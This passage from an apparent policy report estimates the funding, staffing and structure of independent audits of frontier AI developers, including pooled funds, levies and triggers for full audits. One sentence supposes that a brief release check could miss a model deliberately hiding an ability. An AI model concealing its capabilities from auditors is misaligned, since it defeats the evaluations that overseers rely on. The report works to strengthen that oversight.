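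In a pooled fund, developers pay jointly for audits and someone else assigns the auditors. For example, six developers could each pay $4 million a year, and an independent board would assign each one an auditor for three years. A developer could object to its auditor over a conflict of interest or a security problem, but not over an earlier critical report. If a developer fell out with its auditor, the board could move the auditor to another developer at the same fee.

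Under this arrangement, an auditor does not lose a client by writing a critical report. The board could also pay for experts who are idle between releases, and assign two auditors to the same question when a mistake would be especially serious. No single developer would have a reason to pay for this spare capacity.

The auditor would still depend on its customers, however, and it would now have one instead of six. If the developers gained control of the board, an auditor they disliked would have no other customer. Most board members should therefore have no ties to the developers and serve fixed terms. A developer may also trust an assigned auditor less than one it chose, and share less with it, so the contract would have to guarantee access.

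Members would also argue about how much each should contribute. A flat $4 million is 0.8% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $40 billion. Charging by revenue would be fairer but could make the fund depend on its largest member. Any member could also leave a voluntary fund when an auditor found something serious.

A compulsory levy would solve that last problem. Illinois can already divide the cost of administering its AI law among the large developers, but that money does not pay for the audits. Lawmakers would have to extend the levy to cover them and decide who assigns the auditors. They could then combine the Illinois audit duty with California's certified organisations and stop the company under audit from choosing its auditor. This would address the independence problem better than any arrangement now in force, but it would need enough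 qualified people to assign.

### How many people the work takes

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI gives a rough unit of work. Six people for four months is 24 person-months, or two person-years. From this:

- One such audit a year at six developers takes 6 × 2 = 12 person-years.
- One for each of four yearly releases takes 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 person-years.

These totals leave out holidays, training and the auditors' own research. If auditors spend three quarters of their time on audits, the organisations need 16 people for the yearly plan and 64 for the plan that covers every release. Apollo is testing only four claims at OpenAI, so an audit of a whole company could take more people.

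Full audits of every release would also be too slow. If a developer released a model every three months, a four-month audit that began on release day would end a month after the next model came out. Releases also cluster. In September 2026, Anthropic released three models and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Auditing all four on the scale of Apollo's audit would have required 24 people at the same time.

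Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's team at Anthropic have six people each. If these 12 people did nothing else all year, they could just about manage one audit at each of the six developers. Auditing every release would take four times as many people. METR also has work at OpenAI and its own research programme, so it can't assign all its staff to audits.

Money is less scarce than trained auditors. METR has a reported $71 million in funding commitments. At $1 million per audit, the low end of the estimate for moderate assurance, six audits a year would cost $6 million and 24 would cost $24 million. The $71 million would cover the smaller plan for almost 12 years or the larger one for almost three, but METR needs much of it for other work. Computing could also raise the cost. If every audit used as many tokens as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, about $400,000 worth, the larger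 plan would cost nearly $34 million a year. Even that is a small sum for the developers, but spending it wouldn't produce trained auditors.

Some of the work doesn't need experts on AI models. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to check governance and internal controls. The American accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC already jointly offer a standard examination of a company's controls combined with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Firms like these could check access lists, change records and approval procedures at a frontier developer. If they did half of each yearly audit, the six audits would take six person-years from model specialists instead of 12.

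### A yearly audit with shorter checks

Combining yearly audits with checks at each release would use the scarce specialists more carefully. Once a year, an auditor would examine what affects all of a developer's models, such as who approves releases, how the company protects weights, how it isolates its tests and whether it kept its deployment conditions. At each release, a smaller team would confirm which version the developer tested, repeat the most important tests, check that the safeguards are on in every product and look for changes since the yearly audit.

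Suppose a release check takes three people one month, and three releases a year need a full audit. The work for six developers would be:

| Work | Number a year | Effort for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly company audit** | 6 | 24 person-months | 12 person-years |
| **Release check** | 24 | 3 person-months | 6 person-years |
| **Full release audit** | 3 | 24 person-months | 6 person-years |
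| **All work** | | | **24 person-years** |

That is half the effort of a full audit for every release, and it also covers the company as a whole. The saving depends on how many releases need a full audit, and if half of them did, the total would rise to 42 person-years. The short check also gives weaker evidence. Three people may notice in a month that a classifier is off, but they are unlikely to discover that a model is deliberately hiding an ability. Their report should state the level of assurance that a month's work can justify.

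Any of these events would be a good reason for a full audit:

- The developer finds that a model has reached a new capability threshold, or can't rule it out.
- It plans to publish the weights, or to give the model much wider permissions.
- A safeguard fails a test whose pass mark the auditor set in advance.
- An outside evaluator gets a result that contradicts the developer's.
- A serious incident happens, including during training or internal use.
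- The developer refuses access that the auditor needs for its conclusion.

Someone other than the developer has to decide whether one of these events has happened, because the developer has a reason to find that its model is just below the threshold. In a pooled fund, the board could make this decision with advice from the release team.

An incident at one company should also lead to short checks at the others if they could have the same fault. Five checks of three person-months each take 15 person-months, less than the 24 that one full audit takes. The auditors could look for the fault without revealing more about the first company than necessary.

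Some full audits need not delay a release. If a safeguard fails in a product that people already use, the developer can tighten the conditions while the auditors work. It should wait for the audit before publishing weights, because it can't take them back. The hypothetical flaw-finding model falls between these cases. Its developer treats the capability threshold as reached, so the full version needs a full audit, but the public version, with flaw-finding blocked, could go out after a one-month check. The forty security firms would wait up to four months for the full version, which they could use to repair software. If the first month's results were good, the board could let five of the firms start early, on their own systems only.
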